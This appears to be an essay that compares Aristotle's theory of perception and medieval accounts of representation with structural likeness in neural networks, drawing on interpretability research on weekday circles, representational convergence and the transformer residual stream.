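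This handles both tests. White and black exclude each other only when they have natural being, and a plant in the sun receives heat with natural being alone. But we learn little from the theory about what intentional being is, except that something can have a form in this way without having the quality. Caston mentions the suspicion that a distinction so well fitted to the problem may just restate it. Intentional being isn't enough for perception either, because many medieval philosophers thought that forms also have it in mirrors and in the air between the object and the eye.

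The historian Peter King distinguishes four medieval accounts of how a thought or perception comes to be about something. A mental state might represent a thing because it has the same form, because it is a likeness of the thing, because the thing caused it, or because it signifies the thing, roughly as a word does. The alternatives arose partly because the likeness account had weaknesses. If two eggs look exactly the same, for example, a likeness of one is equally a likeness of the other. William of Ockham argued in the fourteenth century that a perception is of one egg rather than the other because that egg caused it. But the causal account has difficulty explaining error, a problem Fodor raised again in the twentieth century.

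### What a neural network could satisfy

Sorabji, Burnyeat, Caston and Roreitner are interpreting a theory about animals, and the following comparisons with neural networks are not theirs.

A network's internal states can't literally take on colours, flavours or smells. They can't satisfy Burnyeat's reading either, because whenever a network's response to a picture changes, some activations have changed, and so has the physical state of the hardware that stores them. Nothing in a computer registers red without an underlying material process. The same is presumably true of brains, which is why Burnyeat thought the theory couldn't be saved.

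The ratio reading is different. Suppose that a network receives two tones at 330 and 220 hertz. Their frequencies stand in the ratio 3:2, which musicians call a fifth, and Greek theorists already defined musical intervals by such ratios. Let one neuron code each tone by dividing its frequency by the sum of the two:

330 / 550 = 0.6 and 220 / 550 = 0.4.

The activations also stand in the ratio 3:2. They make no sound, so the network contains no copy of the interval, but they have the proportion that defines it. This fits Caston's reading exactly, with activations in place of viscous and runny.

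Later parts of the network can use the shared ratio. A neuron that multiplies the first activation by 2 and the second by −3, then adds the results, gets 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0, and it gets 0 for any other fifth. For tones at 4:3, whose activations are about 0.57 and 0.43, it gets about −0.14. So this neuron responds to a property that the state shares with the tones, as a customer's eyes respond to the colour that a paint chip shares with the paint.

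But the network doesn't need to share the ratio to use the information. As with the activations that stood for an object's length, we can change the code and adjust the next neuron to match. For example, adding 0.1 to both activations makes their ratio 7:5 without changing what the network does. If the network instead codes each tone by the logarithm of its frequency, every fifth appears as a fixed difference between two activations rather than a fixed ratio. If we insist on the same ratio, we have to say that the first network receives the form of the interval and the other two don't, although all three can recognise a fifth equally well. It would be more reasonable to require only that relations among the tones correspond to some relations among the states.

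Networks also show how the problem of contraries might be solved. Suppose one neuron's activation equals the brightness of the left half of a picture, and another's equals the brightness of the right half. With white on the left and black on the right, the activations are 1 and 0. A third neuron subtracts the second from the first and gets 1. With the colours swapped it gets −1, and with two equal greys it gets 0. This single neuron responds to both colours at once without having to be in two contrary states, because it registers only their difference. Aristotle's puzzle assumes that whatever compares two qualities must take on both, which is false in this network. He may have had something like this in mind with the point that counts as two.

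Caston accepts that proportions alone leave open what a state represents. Tones at 660 and 440 hertz also give 0.6 and 0.4, and so would a grey made of three parts white to two parts black in a network that coded its two ingredients. Crimson and spicy could have the same ratio, but they would still differ because one is a proportion of white to black and the other of sweet to bitter, and because each acts on its own organ. The groove of a record has the proportions of a piece of music, but it needs a record player to turn them back into music. In a network, the wiring before and after the state would have to determine which property the ratio represents.

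Roreitner's condition is harder to meet. On his reading, the interval would have to be present in the network as the interval of those tones, for as long as the tones were acting on the network. But the ratio 3:2 belongs to the activations themselves. They would have the same ratio if someone had typed them in, and nothing about the two numbers makes it the ratio of the tones.

Part of this is easy to build by connecting the network to a microphone, so that its state lasts only while the tones do. Many networks instead process a stored file, and their state is the same whether the tones are sounding now or stopped years ago. We could also imitate the way the organ pushes back. The network would subtract its own estimate p from an incoming signal x, then add half of the remainder to p, and repeat this at every step. If x is 0.6 and p starts at 0, p goes to 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and on towards 0.6.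 The remainder returns to its neutral value of zero, as the organ does, and p measures the signal.

But p is just another number in the network, and it is p that approaches 0.6. We can say that p represents the signal's strength as belonging to the signal, and might defend this by pointing to how the rest of the network uses p, for example to adjust the volume of the source. That would be an explanation by use, like Millikan's, rather than by the mechanism, which a thermostat also has. Roreitner relies here on the soul's goal, whereas a network has at most the goal that training or its users have given it.

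Perception may also be the wrong comparison for most networks. Aristotle thought that perceiving a sense's own special qualities, such as colour for sight, is always or almost always true. This makes sense if the perceiver receives the object's own form, but the states that interpretability researchers study can be false. Aristotle used another word, *phantasia*, for the traces that perception leaves behind and that we use in remembering and dreaming. According to Caston, these traces resemble the perceptions they come from, can concern things that are no longer there, and can be false. Aristotle's explicit appeal to proportions comes in his account of how we think with these traces.

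Suppose tones at 4:3 are playing and a fault in the network produces 0.6 and 0.4. The state's ratio is 3:2, so it resembles a fifth. It is wrong about the tones that are playing, and it is connected to them because they caused it. So even where a network's state has the right kind of likeness, the likeness can determine only how the state presents the tones, and something else has to determine which tones it presents.

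## Likeness of structure between activations and the world

If a network codes each tone by the logarithm of its frequency, the activations for two tones a fifth apart always differ by the same amount. The tones' frequencies are in the ratio 3:2, but the activations need not be. The activations are structurally like the tones because relations between tones correspond to relations between activations.

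To define it, let f be a map that assigns an internal state to each thing in some domain. Let R be a relation among the things and R* a relation among the states. The map preserves R if, for all things x and y,

x R y exactly when f(x) R* f(y).

In the earlier example where a neuron's activation is a tenth of an object's length, R is "longer than" and R* is "greater than". The reversed code, which gives longer objects smaller activations, also preserves "longer than", but with "less than" as R*. Structural likeness holds between two whole sets. The members of one set need not share any quality with the members of the other, such as the colour a paint chip shares with a wall.

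The psychologist Roger Shepard called this kind of match second-order isomorphism. He argued that a mental representation of a square need not be square, but should be more like the representation of a rectangle than that of a taste. In 1970 he and Susan Chipman reported an experiment in which people judged how similar the shapes of US states were, first from the names alone and then from outlines. The two sets of judgements followed much the same pattern, so people's memories of the shapes seem to preserve the similarities among them.

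*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses the best-known example of structural likeness from neuroscience. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus is most active in one location, and cells for adjacent locations strongly excite each other, so the strength of the connection between two cells corresponds to how close their locations are. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain runs this network independently of where the rat is and finds a short path by following the connections. Robert Cummins, William Ramsey, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie are among the philosophers who base accounts of representation on structural likeness. Some philosophers think only structural likeness can ground representation, while others think correlation can too. They rarely claim that likeness alone is enough.

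### Seven days on a circle

The days of the week form a cycle, which a circle can preserve and a list of numbers cannot. Put Monday at the point (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1, and each later day another 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees round:

| Day | State | Distance from Monday on the circle | Distance from Monday if the days are numbered 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | 0 | 0 |
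| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.87 | 1 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1.56 | 2 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 1.95 | 3 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | 1.95 | 4 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | 1.56 | 5 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.87 | 6 |

On the circle, Sunday and Tuesday are equally far from Monday, which is correct because each is one day away, but in the numbered list Sunday is the furthest day from Monday.

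The circle also makes it easy to add days. Adding three days is a rotation of about 154 degrees, which turns the state (x, y) into

(−0.90x − 0.43y, 0.43x − 0.90y).

Applying this rotation to Friday gives (1, 0), up to rounding, which is Monday. A layer can do the rotation with four fixed weights that work for every day. If the days are instead numbered 1 to 7, adding 3 correctly takes Monday to Thursday but takes Friday to 8, so the network needs an extra non-linear step that subtracts 7 from any sum above 7.

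Both codes carry the same information about the day. The circle also leaves some relations out. Saturday and Sunday are no closer together on it than Sunday and Monday, although Saturday and Sunday make up the weekend. Anyone claiming structural likeness therefore has to specify which relations the states preserve.

### Circles, helices and other curves in language models

In its usual form, the linear representation hypothesis is that every feature is a single direction. If so, no feature could be a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looks for exceptions. It calls a multidimensional feature reducible if some choice of axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. It suggests latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts. A circle is hard to split this way because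 its two coordinates depend on each other. In the table above, if the first number is 0.62, the second is either 0.78 or −0.78.

Engels and colleagues searched the states of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using sparse autoencoders trained on those states. An autoencoder could represent a circle with two features, one for each axis, but both would be active at most points. Training penalizes activity, so the autoencoder tends to learn many features that point to different parts of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped features with similar directions, rebuilt the states from one group at a time, and examined the results by eye and with numerical tests of reducibility. The days of the week and the months lay around circles in the right order in both models, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The researchers may have noticed these groups because they looked circular, but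 that would not explain why the days were in calendar order.

Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models added days or months, and concluded that the models use the circles in the computation. Feucht and colleagues cast doubt on this in 2026, arguing that Llama solves such problems by ordinary base-10 addition. If they are right, a model can have a circular code for the days without using the circle to add them.

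Other reported codes combine a cycle with a scale. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found helices for numbers. A simple helix that turns once every ten numbers would code n as

(n/10, cos(36° × n), sin(36° × n)).

The last two coordinates are the same for 27 and 37 because both end in 7, but the first coordinate differs. The code therefore preserves both the order of the numbers and the cycle of their final digits.

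When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width, it has to keep track of how many characters the current line already contains. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that the model's internal states for successive counts lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions. This curve is longer than a straight line across the same region, so it can keep neighbouring counts further apart.

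### Is the ring of weekdays continuous?

A circle of states for the days of the week has a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday. If the likeness extends to such points, this one should represent something, perhaps midnight or uncertainty about which day it is. Engels and colleagues found that mentioning an early hour shifted the state for a day towards the previous day, and mentioning a late hour shifted it towards the next. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) drew a smooth curve through the average states for the seven days. When they steered a model's activations near the output along this curve, its predictions changed smoothly.

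Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between the days mean anything, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They steered along the same kind of curve, but at the second layer, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." As they moved steadily along the curve, the model's predictions barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. Steering at layer 28, near the output, had a smoother effect. This would be expected even if the points between the days mean nothing, because the output scores depend almost directly on the late states. A state between two days therefore produces intermediate scores whether or not the model ever reaches it without steering.

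The position on the ring did not encode the time of day either. Across 22 clock hours, mentioning the time moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved the state about as much as mentioning the time did. Gupta and colleagues then steered the state for the day up to halfway towards its neighbour in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Equally large steps in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the predicted hour 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier.

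Uncertainty between two days did not produce states in the gaps between days on the ring either. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", Gupta and colleagues found the state near the line from the ring's centre to one day or the other. As the two days became equally likely, the state's distance from the centre fell by 21% to 27%.

In excerpts from the web, states for the same day of the week were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text shifted the states for all seven days together. To remove this shift, the researchers made seven versions of each excerpt, one ending in each day, and subtracted the average of the seven states from each. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven separate clusters rather than states spread around the whole ring.

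These results support a match between seven days and seven states that preserves which day comes next, but not one that extends to the hours between. The names of the days are discrete, and the model's scores for those names account for much of the step pattern, so the results might differ for other codes, such as one for colour, which varies continuously. Gupta and colleagues also say that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity to small changes reliably marks the states that a model normally produces.

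### Maps of places, dates and colours

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the states of Llama-2 and Pythia models and used them to estimate where landmarks are and when events took place. Along the direction for time, the states for events were ordered by date.

A linear probe that recovers a map of places reads only a few directions out of thousands, so its success doesn't show that the model's states for nearby places are close together in the full space. The state for Paris could be closer to the state for Tokyo than to the one for Lyon because Paris and Tokyo are both capitals. The probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the distances on the map.

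Williams adds that the states may match the world only because they match the statistics of text. People tend to mention neighbouring towns together, so a map of how often place names occur together might look much like a map of the Earth. If the model predicts text by using the map of co-occurrences, that map's resemblance to a map of the Earth is a side effect.

Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave colour words to BERT and two similar models, all trained only on text. They compared the resulting states with CIELAB, a system of coordinates for colours as people perceive them. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar states, and the match was modest but statistically significant. The models may have learned these similarities from the way people use colour words.

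### Comparing two systems through their similarities

A model's states may have 768 dimensions and CIELAB has three, so we can't compare their coordinates one by one. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, avoids this by comparing distances within each system. Suppose that one network codes red, orange and blue as 0, 1 and 4 in a single neuron, and that another codes them as (0, 0), (1.2, 1.6) and (4.8, 6.4):

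| Pair | Distance in the first network | Distance in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 1 | 2 |
| Orange and blue | 3 | 6 |
| Red and blue | 4 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns of distances is 1, although the networks have different numbers of neurons and no neuron in one behaves like any neuron in the other. The same procedure can compare a network with a brain or with people's judgements.

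Kernel alignment compares similarities instead of distances. For each network, subtract its average state from every state, then multiply each pair of states together entry by entry and add up the products. If K and L are the resulting tables for the two networks, centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. In the colour example every entry of L is four times the matching entry of K, so CKA is 1.

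Another measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, ignores the sizes of the distances. For each input, it finds the k closest other inputs in each network and calculates the fraction that the two lists share. It and CKA can give very different results. Suppose one network places "cat" and "kitten" at 0 and 1, "car" and "lorry" at 10 and 11, and "rose" and "tulip" at 100 and 101, and another network swaps the positions of the vehicles and the flowers. Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for k = 1 is complete, but CKA is only about 0.11.

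### Do capable networks converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their states converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their main evidence came from images paired with captions. The more capable a language model was, the more closely the similarities among its states for the captions matched the similarities among a vision model's states for the images.

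Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that larger networks can score higher by chance. States with more dimensions give a higher CKA even when the two networks are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers to compare, and the highest of many chance scores is likely to exceed the highest of a few.

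To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then recalculated the best score over all pairs of layers. Repeating this gives a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0),

where s is the original score. With s = 0.50 and τ = 0.40, it is about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to which, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after the discussion of relatives in Aristotle's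 *Categories*, not his theory that the senses receive ratios.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration may have removed the trend in CKA. If two unrelated networks each spread their states evenly over 100 dimensions, their average CKA on 1,024 inputs is 100/1,023, or about 0.10. With 400 dimensions it is 0.39. The chance overlap for ten nearest neighbours is about 0.01 in both cases. When researchers calibrate the best score over all layers, the layers with the highest effective dimensionality largely determine the threshold, even if the best real match is between other layers. Calibration can therefore subtract more from a larger model's score because of layers that did not produce that score.

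In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the best score changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, the correlation only fell from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question. Their evidence is limited, since two of the families had only three model sizes. Normalising the states differently also reversed the trends of both CKA and neighbour overlap at the middle layer of one family.

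The models' agreement about neighbours is also modest. On 256 images, the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues tested typically shared 9.1% of their ten nearest neighbours. On 16,384 images they shared 0.85%. Koepke and colleagues (2026) had taken a similar fall to mean that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues reply that an image's ten nearest neighbours among 16,384 are much closer to the image than its ten nearest among 256, so the larger test requires finer agreement. The overlap expected by chance also falls, from 3.9% to 0.06%, so the measured overlap rises from about twice the chance level to about fourteen times. The models agree far more than unrelated networks would, but they still disagree about most of the closest matches.

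Two networks could learn the same relations between inputs but place those inputs at different distances from each other. Shi and colleagues prove this for a small idealised model, in which two training objectives produce the same order of distances but different geometries. In the real vision and language models, however, stretching the distances without changing their order explained almost none of the remaining difference. The models also differ in which inputs they place closer together.

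### What alignment between models leaves open

Landau and Keren argue that even if two networks had identical patterns of similarity between inputs, this would not show what their states represent. The match would be consistent with a claim about the structure of reality, but also with the weaker claim that training on large datasets produces similar useful structures.

A vision model and a language model may both have activations for cats that are close to their activations for sofas. This shared structure could reflect the fact that cats spend time on sofas, that people like to photograph them there, or that people write captions about it. Finding the same structure in a third network trained on similar material would strengthen the evidence of convergence but would not help to choose between these explanations. Landau and Keren therefore suggest asking what the shared structure does for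 each network in particular tasks.

We can still learn something from alignment about how networks work. Sun and Toneva built small transformers to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sort the list, and the other two count to find duplicates. They made 100 versions of each and tested whether similarity between states could distinguish networks that used different algorithms. On their measure, a score of 1 means that similarity can't separate two groups. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting ones. Similarity of states revealed a shared method here, but it would be the same whether the numbers stood for houses or guests.

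### Objections to resemblance

Theophrastus's objection that likeness is symmetric applies here too, and Nelson Goodman raised it about pictures. A portrait may represent the Duke of Wellington, but the Duke doesn't represent the portrait. If the seven states are structurally like the week, the week is also structurally like them, so likeness alone doesn't explain why the states represent the week and not the reverse. Defenders can reply that a network uses its states to deal with days, whereas nothing uses the days to deal with the states. This is a good reply, but it explains the direction of representation by use rather than likeness.

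Likeness of structure is easy to find, as the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928. If we pair any seven states of any network with the days of the week at random, we can define a relation that holds between two states exactly when their days are consecutive. The pairing then preserves the order of the week, because we defined the relation that way.

The obvious remedy is to require a relation that wasn't invented to produce the match, such as distance. Gupta and colleagues measured the distances between the average states for the seven days in the full activation space, and the shortest closed loop through all seven followed the calendar. Seven points can be joined in 360 different loops, so if the distances had nothing to do with the days, this would happen in about one case in 360. A circle that appears only in a specially chosen plane would be much weaker evidence, because for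 almost any seven high-dimensional vectors, some linear map will place them at any seven points on a plane, in any order.

Another objection is that one structure fits many domains. The ring of states matches the days of the week, but it also matches seven seats at a round table. Even if we know that the states stand for days, we can rotate the labels or reverse their direction, which gives 14 ways to match states to days so that neighbours stay neighbours. We therefore can't work out from the shape alone which state stands for Monday.

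We can identify the state for Monday by its causes and effects, since the word "Monday" produces it and later layers respond to it by treating the day as Monday. This brings back the disjunction problem, because the state might represent the day or only the word. Structure still contributes something, because once we have identified the states for Monday and Tuesday, the order of the ring determines which days the other five states stand for.

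### Structure that the network exploits

Most philosophers who rely on structural likeness answer these objections by saying that a likeness counts as representation only if the system exploits it. Williams divides this into two requirements. Later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the states, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the relations in the world. If the neurons in someone's brain differed in colour, their colours might match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain would respond to them. Distances between states in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids, but the match wouldn't help the frog catch flies.

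A network can respond to relations among the states for all seven days even when a sentence mentions only one. The rotation uses the same four weights to add three days to any day of the week, which works only because the states are evenly spaced around the circle. A network that uses such a structure can apply one rule where it would otherwise need a separate rule for each case.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found something like this in language models asked to name capitals. In certain layers, adding a particular vector changed the model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the state favoured "China", adding the same vector made the model answer "Beijing". One vector can work for many countries only if the difference between the state for a country and the state for its capital is roughly the same in each case. The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, so the relation was far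 from perfect.

A more direct test is to alter the geometry and observe how the network's answers change. Suppose that a network adds three days by rotation, and a researcher moves the state for Friday halfway to Saturday. The result should lie halfway between Monday and Tuesday, and the network should give the two answers similar probabilities. If the network had a separate entry for each day, it would keep answering "Monday" until the state crossed some boundary, then switch to "Tuesday". Gupta and colleagues observed step-like changes, which seem to fit separate entries better, and these also appeared with questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?"

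The network could still be using the circle, though. It could first move the altered state to the nearest day and only then rotate it, which would also produce steps. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to alter the state in the layer that does the addition. The calendar order of the states is well established, but until someone runs that experiment, its role in the models' arithmetic will remain uncertain.

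Chen and colleagues (2023) altered how closely models' internal states matched real geography. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the states of DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. When a prompt mentioned Tokyo, for example, they moved the state towards or away from values that the probe would read as Tokyo's true position. Moving states away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, while moving them closer helped only slightly. So the models did worse when the match was worse, as they must if they exploit it. But the researchers moved the state for only one city at a time. This could have damaged the state's information about that city, which would make the models do worse even if they don't rely on the city's distances from others.

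The states might also match the structure of the text better than they match the structure of the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a version of the symbol grounding problem in which an octopus learns to imitate telegraph messages about coconuts but has never encountered a coconut. Structural likeness offers a possible answer, since a pattern among signals can match a pattern among things the octopus has never encountered. Williams thinks this match could be enough for representation only if it helps explain the octopus's success.

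Williams suggests a way to test whether a language model's internal states represent the structure of the world or that of word use. The two can differ, since writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra. A researcher could adjust the states to fit each structure more closely in turn and see which adjustment improves the model's performance more.

What counts as an improvement depends on whether the model was trained only to predict text or also on human feedback, as with the colour of the Golden Gate Bridge. Even a model that only predicts text might use the real pattern. To continue a text by someone bad at geography, for example, it could start from the true capitals and adjust for the writer's mistakes.

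Williams objects that Chen and colleagues should have measured whether the models' answers were probable continuations, not whether they were true, because DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo were not trained on human feedback. Chen and colleagues also altered only how well the activations matched real locations. A map of how place names occur together in text might have explained the models' success equally well.

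## Perception through a medium, and networks as channels

On several of the accounts discussed so far, what a state represents depends partly on what later layers do with it. But a state can also pass something on without adding to it, as air passes on the colour of an apple without seeing the apple. Aristotle had to explain why air doesn't see, because on his theory its role in seeing seems much like the eye's.

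### The transparent

Aristotle held that nothing acts on a distant thing directly, so something between an apple and the eye must pass on the apple's effect. For sight, this medium is the transparent, such as air or water with light in it. The apple's colour moves the transparent, and the transparent moves the eye. If you press the apple against your eye, leaving no medium between them, you don't see its colour. He extended the rule even to touch and taste, taking flesh as their medium and the heart as their organ.

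Aristotle says that what takes on colour is itself colourless. He defines colour as a limit of the translucent in a bounded body, so an apple has a fixed colour because it has a definite surface. Air has no stable surface of its own. As Caston explains, transparent things have a colour only extrinsically, through the colour of something else.

Plotinus, a third-century AD philosopher, thought that such a medium would interfere with seeing. When a distant fire warms the air around you, you feel the warm air and not the fire. So if the apple first affects the air, why do you see the apple and not the air?

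Arsenault (2026), in *Aristotle on Perception at a Distance*, answers on Aristotle's behalf with the example of a lunar eclipse. The darkness is in the moon, but it is an effect of the earth and lasts only as long as the earth blocks the sunlight. Similarly, the effect of an apple's colour is in the air but remains "of" the apple. Air warmed by a fire, by contrast, is warm in its own right and stays warm for a while after the fire goes out.

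The distinction is useful, but continued dependence can't be the whole answer to Plotinus. During a lunar eclipse, the moon's darkness depends on the earth throughout, yet someone watching the moon go dark doesn't see the earth. Smells are also awkward for the account, since a smell can linger in the fridge after someone has eaten the cheese. Arsenault discusses this case and finds no explicit opinion in Aristotle on whether we still smell the cheese.

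### Crossing lines of sight

Alexander of Aphrodisias raised the case of two people whose lines of sight cross. Suppose I am looking at snow and you are looking at coal. If the air where our lines of sight cross had to turn white to show me the snow, it couldn't also turn black to show you the coal. We can both see, so the air must pass on colours without having them in the way snow and coal do.

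Roreitner (2025), in *The Flesh and Bones of Perception*, describes Aristotle's media as conductors of qualities. Each portion of air passes the effect on to the next before it can take on the quality itself. The same portion can therefore transmit white in one direction and black in another. Snow can also keep affecting the air, because the air never becomes white.

Conductors differ in quality. The transparent may be a perfect one, since on Aristotle's theory it transmits colours instantly over any distance. Flesh is a poor conductor of cold, because if you hold a snowball long enough, your hand gets cold and you begin to feel your hand instead of the snow.

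Roreitner generally treats conduction as a basic power of the medium. He thinks it would explain nothing about conduction to say that the air carries a colour in code, for example as a ratio in some other pair of qualities. If the air came to have the coded quality as its own, the snow could no longer affect it in the same way, and we would also have to explain why we see white instead of the code. He does allow a code for sound, which Aristotle describes as a motion of the air.

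A code and a conductor can be the same thing, even if that is right about Aristotle. Two beams of light add up where they cross, then each continues as if the other had not been there. The light has a wavelength, which is not itself a colour, and it leaves the air unchanged after passing through. Treating conduction as basic means only that the air can carry light in this way.

### What is there to smelling besides being affected?

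At the end of *De Anima* II.12, Aristotle asks whether an odour can affect something that cannot smell. He grants that it affects air, since air can take on a smell. He then asks what smelling is besides being affected, and answers that smelling is perceiving, whereas the affected air quickly becomes perceptible.

Roreitner considers the smelly air a failed conductor. Once the air itself smells of bacon, it becomes another thing to smell and no longer passes on the smell of the bacon in the pan. This explains how air fails as a medium, but not what a nose does that a good conductor doesn't.

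One answer is that the animal has awareness and the air doesn't. On Burnyeat's reading, smelling is only awareness, while others think it combines an ordinary effect with awareness. Editors who favour the second reading have often printed an extra word, so that smelling is "also" perceiving. Part of their evidence was a supposed correction in one manuscript, which according to Roreitner seems to be an unusually large comma. With or without the extra word, this answer doesn't explain how the animal comes to have awareness.

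Another answer is that an animal has the capacity to perceive and air doesn't. This is true but circular, at least for Aristotle, who insists that we define a capacity by its activity. Roreitner gives the example of a glass of water. If a definition of seeing also fits the water, we can't fix the definition by adding that water has no soul capable of seeing, because the definition was supposed to explain what such a soul can do.

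The remaining answer is that the nose discriminates between odours. It receives an odour but also counteracts the odour's effect, which keeps the nose in its neutral state, and in doing so it tells that odour apart from others. Another chapter, *Perception as a Discriminative Activity* (Roreitner, 2025), compares this to sifting. On this view, smelling is a particular way of being affected and needs no separate ingredient.

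Alexander gave a related answer. As Attila Hangai explains in Bennett and Toivanen's *Philosophical Problems in Sense Perception* (2020), Alexander held that perception is a judgement, although it comes about through a change in the body. The air at the crossing point makes no such judgement. White and black are opposites, but the judgements that the snow is white and that the coal is black are not, since both can be true. The opposite of "the snow is white" is "the snow is black".

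Alexander also thought that the eyes pass their changes on to a central organ, where judging happens. On this view the eye is partly a medium too, so the start of the body doesn't mark the end of the channel.

Discrimination is the most useful of these answers for neural networks, because we can check for it without knowing whether the network is aware. A neuron that is active only when its input is above a threshold sorts its inputs, which clear air doesn't do. That makes the neuron a better candidate for representing something, but sorting may not be enough, since a thermostat also sorts temperatures.

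### Reading from and writing to the residual stream

In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described a transformer's residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. All the processing takes place in the layers, which communicate through the stream. In a simple case, a part of a layer reads by multiplying the vector h by a list of weights r. It applies some function f to the result and writes along a direction w:

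h′ = h + f(r · h)w.

In "The keys to the cabinet", let the first number of each vector code the noun at that position, with 1 for plural and −1 for singular. Let the second number code the subject of the sentence. The vector at "cabinet" starts as (−1, 0). An attention head then reads the 1 from the vector at "keys" and writes it along the second direction at "cabinet":

(−1, 0) + (0, 1) = (−1, 1).

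The vector at "cabinet" now carries both "singular" and "plural". A neuron with weights (1, 0) computes −1 from it, and a neuron with weights (0, 1) computes 1. This is close to Alexander's case, since one vector carries opposite values to two neurons without mixing them. The values stay separate because they lie along different directions. If the head had written along the first direction instead, the result would have been (−1 + 1, 0), or (0, 0), and both values would have been lost.

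However, an eye and a neuron separate the values differently. The only light that reaches my eye from the snow's direction is light from the snow, whereas every neuron in a layer receives the whole vector and picks out a part with its weights. If two directions in the stream are not quite at right angles, as in superposition, a neuron that reads the value along one also picks up a little of the value along the other.

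Features can also weaken one another's effect, whereas the brightness of your coal doesn't affect how I see my snow. Most transformers rescale the vector to a roughly fixed length before a layer reads it. Suppose for simplicity that this length is 1, and that the vector at "cabinet" has a third entry, so that it is (−1, 1, 0). Its length before rescaling is √2, so the neuron that reads the subject's number gets 1/√2, or about 0.71. If another component writes 5 in the third entry, the length before rescaling rises to √27 and the same neuron gets only about 0.19.

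Layers can also remove information from the stream. A component that reads the 1 from the second place and adds −1 there turns (−1, 1) back into (−1, 0). Elhage and colleagues suggested that some neurons and attention heads do this to free up space in the stream. Other components replace what they read with something new, such as a value that depends on two features together. So only the running total between layers resembles the air, while the layers are more like people in a row who each listen, think and speak.

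Training also shaped what the residual stream carries. Eyes evolved to suit light, which did not change in response, but the parts of a transformer that write to the stream and the parts that read from it adjusted to each other. A direction may mean "plural" only because both sides came to use it that way. Any normal eye can see through the same air, but another network that had learned the same task from a different starting point probably could not use this one's vectors.

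### Does a state transmit or represent?

The difference between transmitting and representing doesn't always follow the boundary between stream and layers, so it is better to decide case by case.

A transformer turns each token into a vector, its input embedding, by looking it up in a table before the first layer runs. The embedding for "keys" is the same in every sentence, so it can't represent that the subject is plural. In "The box for the keys", for example, the subject is singular. But training set the values in the table, and if later layers use part of the embedding for "keys" as a sign of a plural noun, that part can represent the word as a plural noun. That representation can be wrong, as in "She keys in the code", where "keys" is a verb and later layers have to correct for it. Treated as just a label for the token, the embedding is wrong only if the lookup fails.

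Suppose layer 5 writes a 1 along a direction w when the subject is plural, layers 6 to 15 leave this value unchanged, and layer 16 uses it to favour "are". A probe will find the value after every layer from 5 to 15, and changing it at any of these eleven points will change the verb, so the usual tests of information and use give the same result at each point. The network seems to represent the subject as plural throughout, but this is a single representation that persists. Success at all eleven points therefore shows how long the value lasts, but provides much less than eleven independent pieces of evidence about what it means.

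Because every layer adds to the stream, a researcher can check whether the value really just persists. If h₅ is the vector after layer 5 and u₆ to u₁₅ are the updates from the next ten layers, then

w · h₁₅ = w · h₅ + w · u₆ + … + w · u₁₅.

In pure copying, each of the ten added terms is zero. If one term is −1 and a later one is 1, the final value is the same, but one layer removed the value and a later layer wrote it back. The later layer may have recomputed the subject's number, in which case its value could be right even when the original was wrong.

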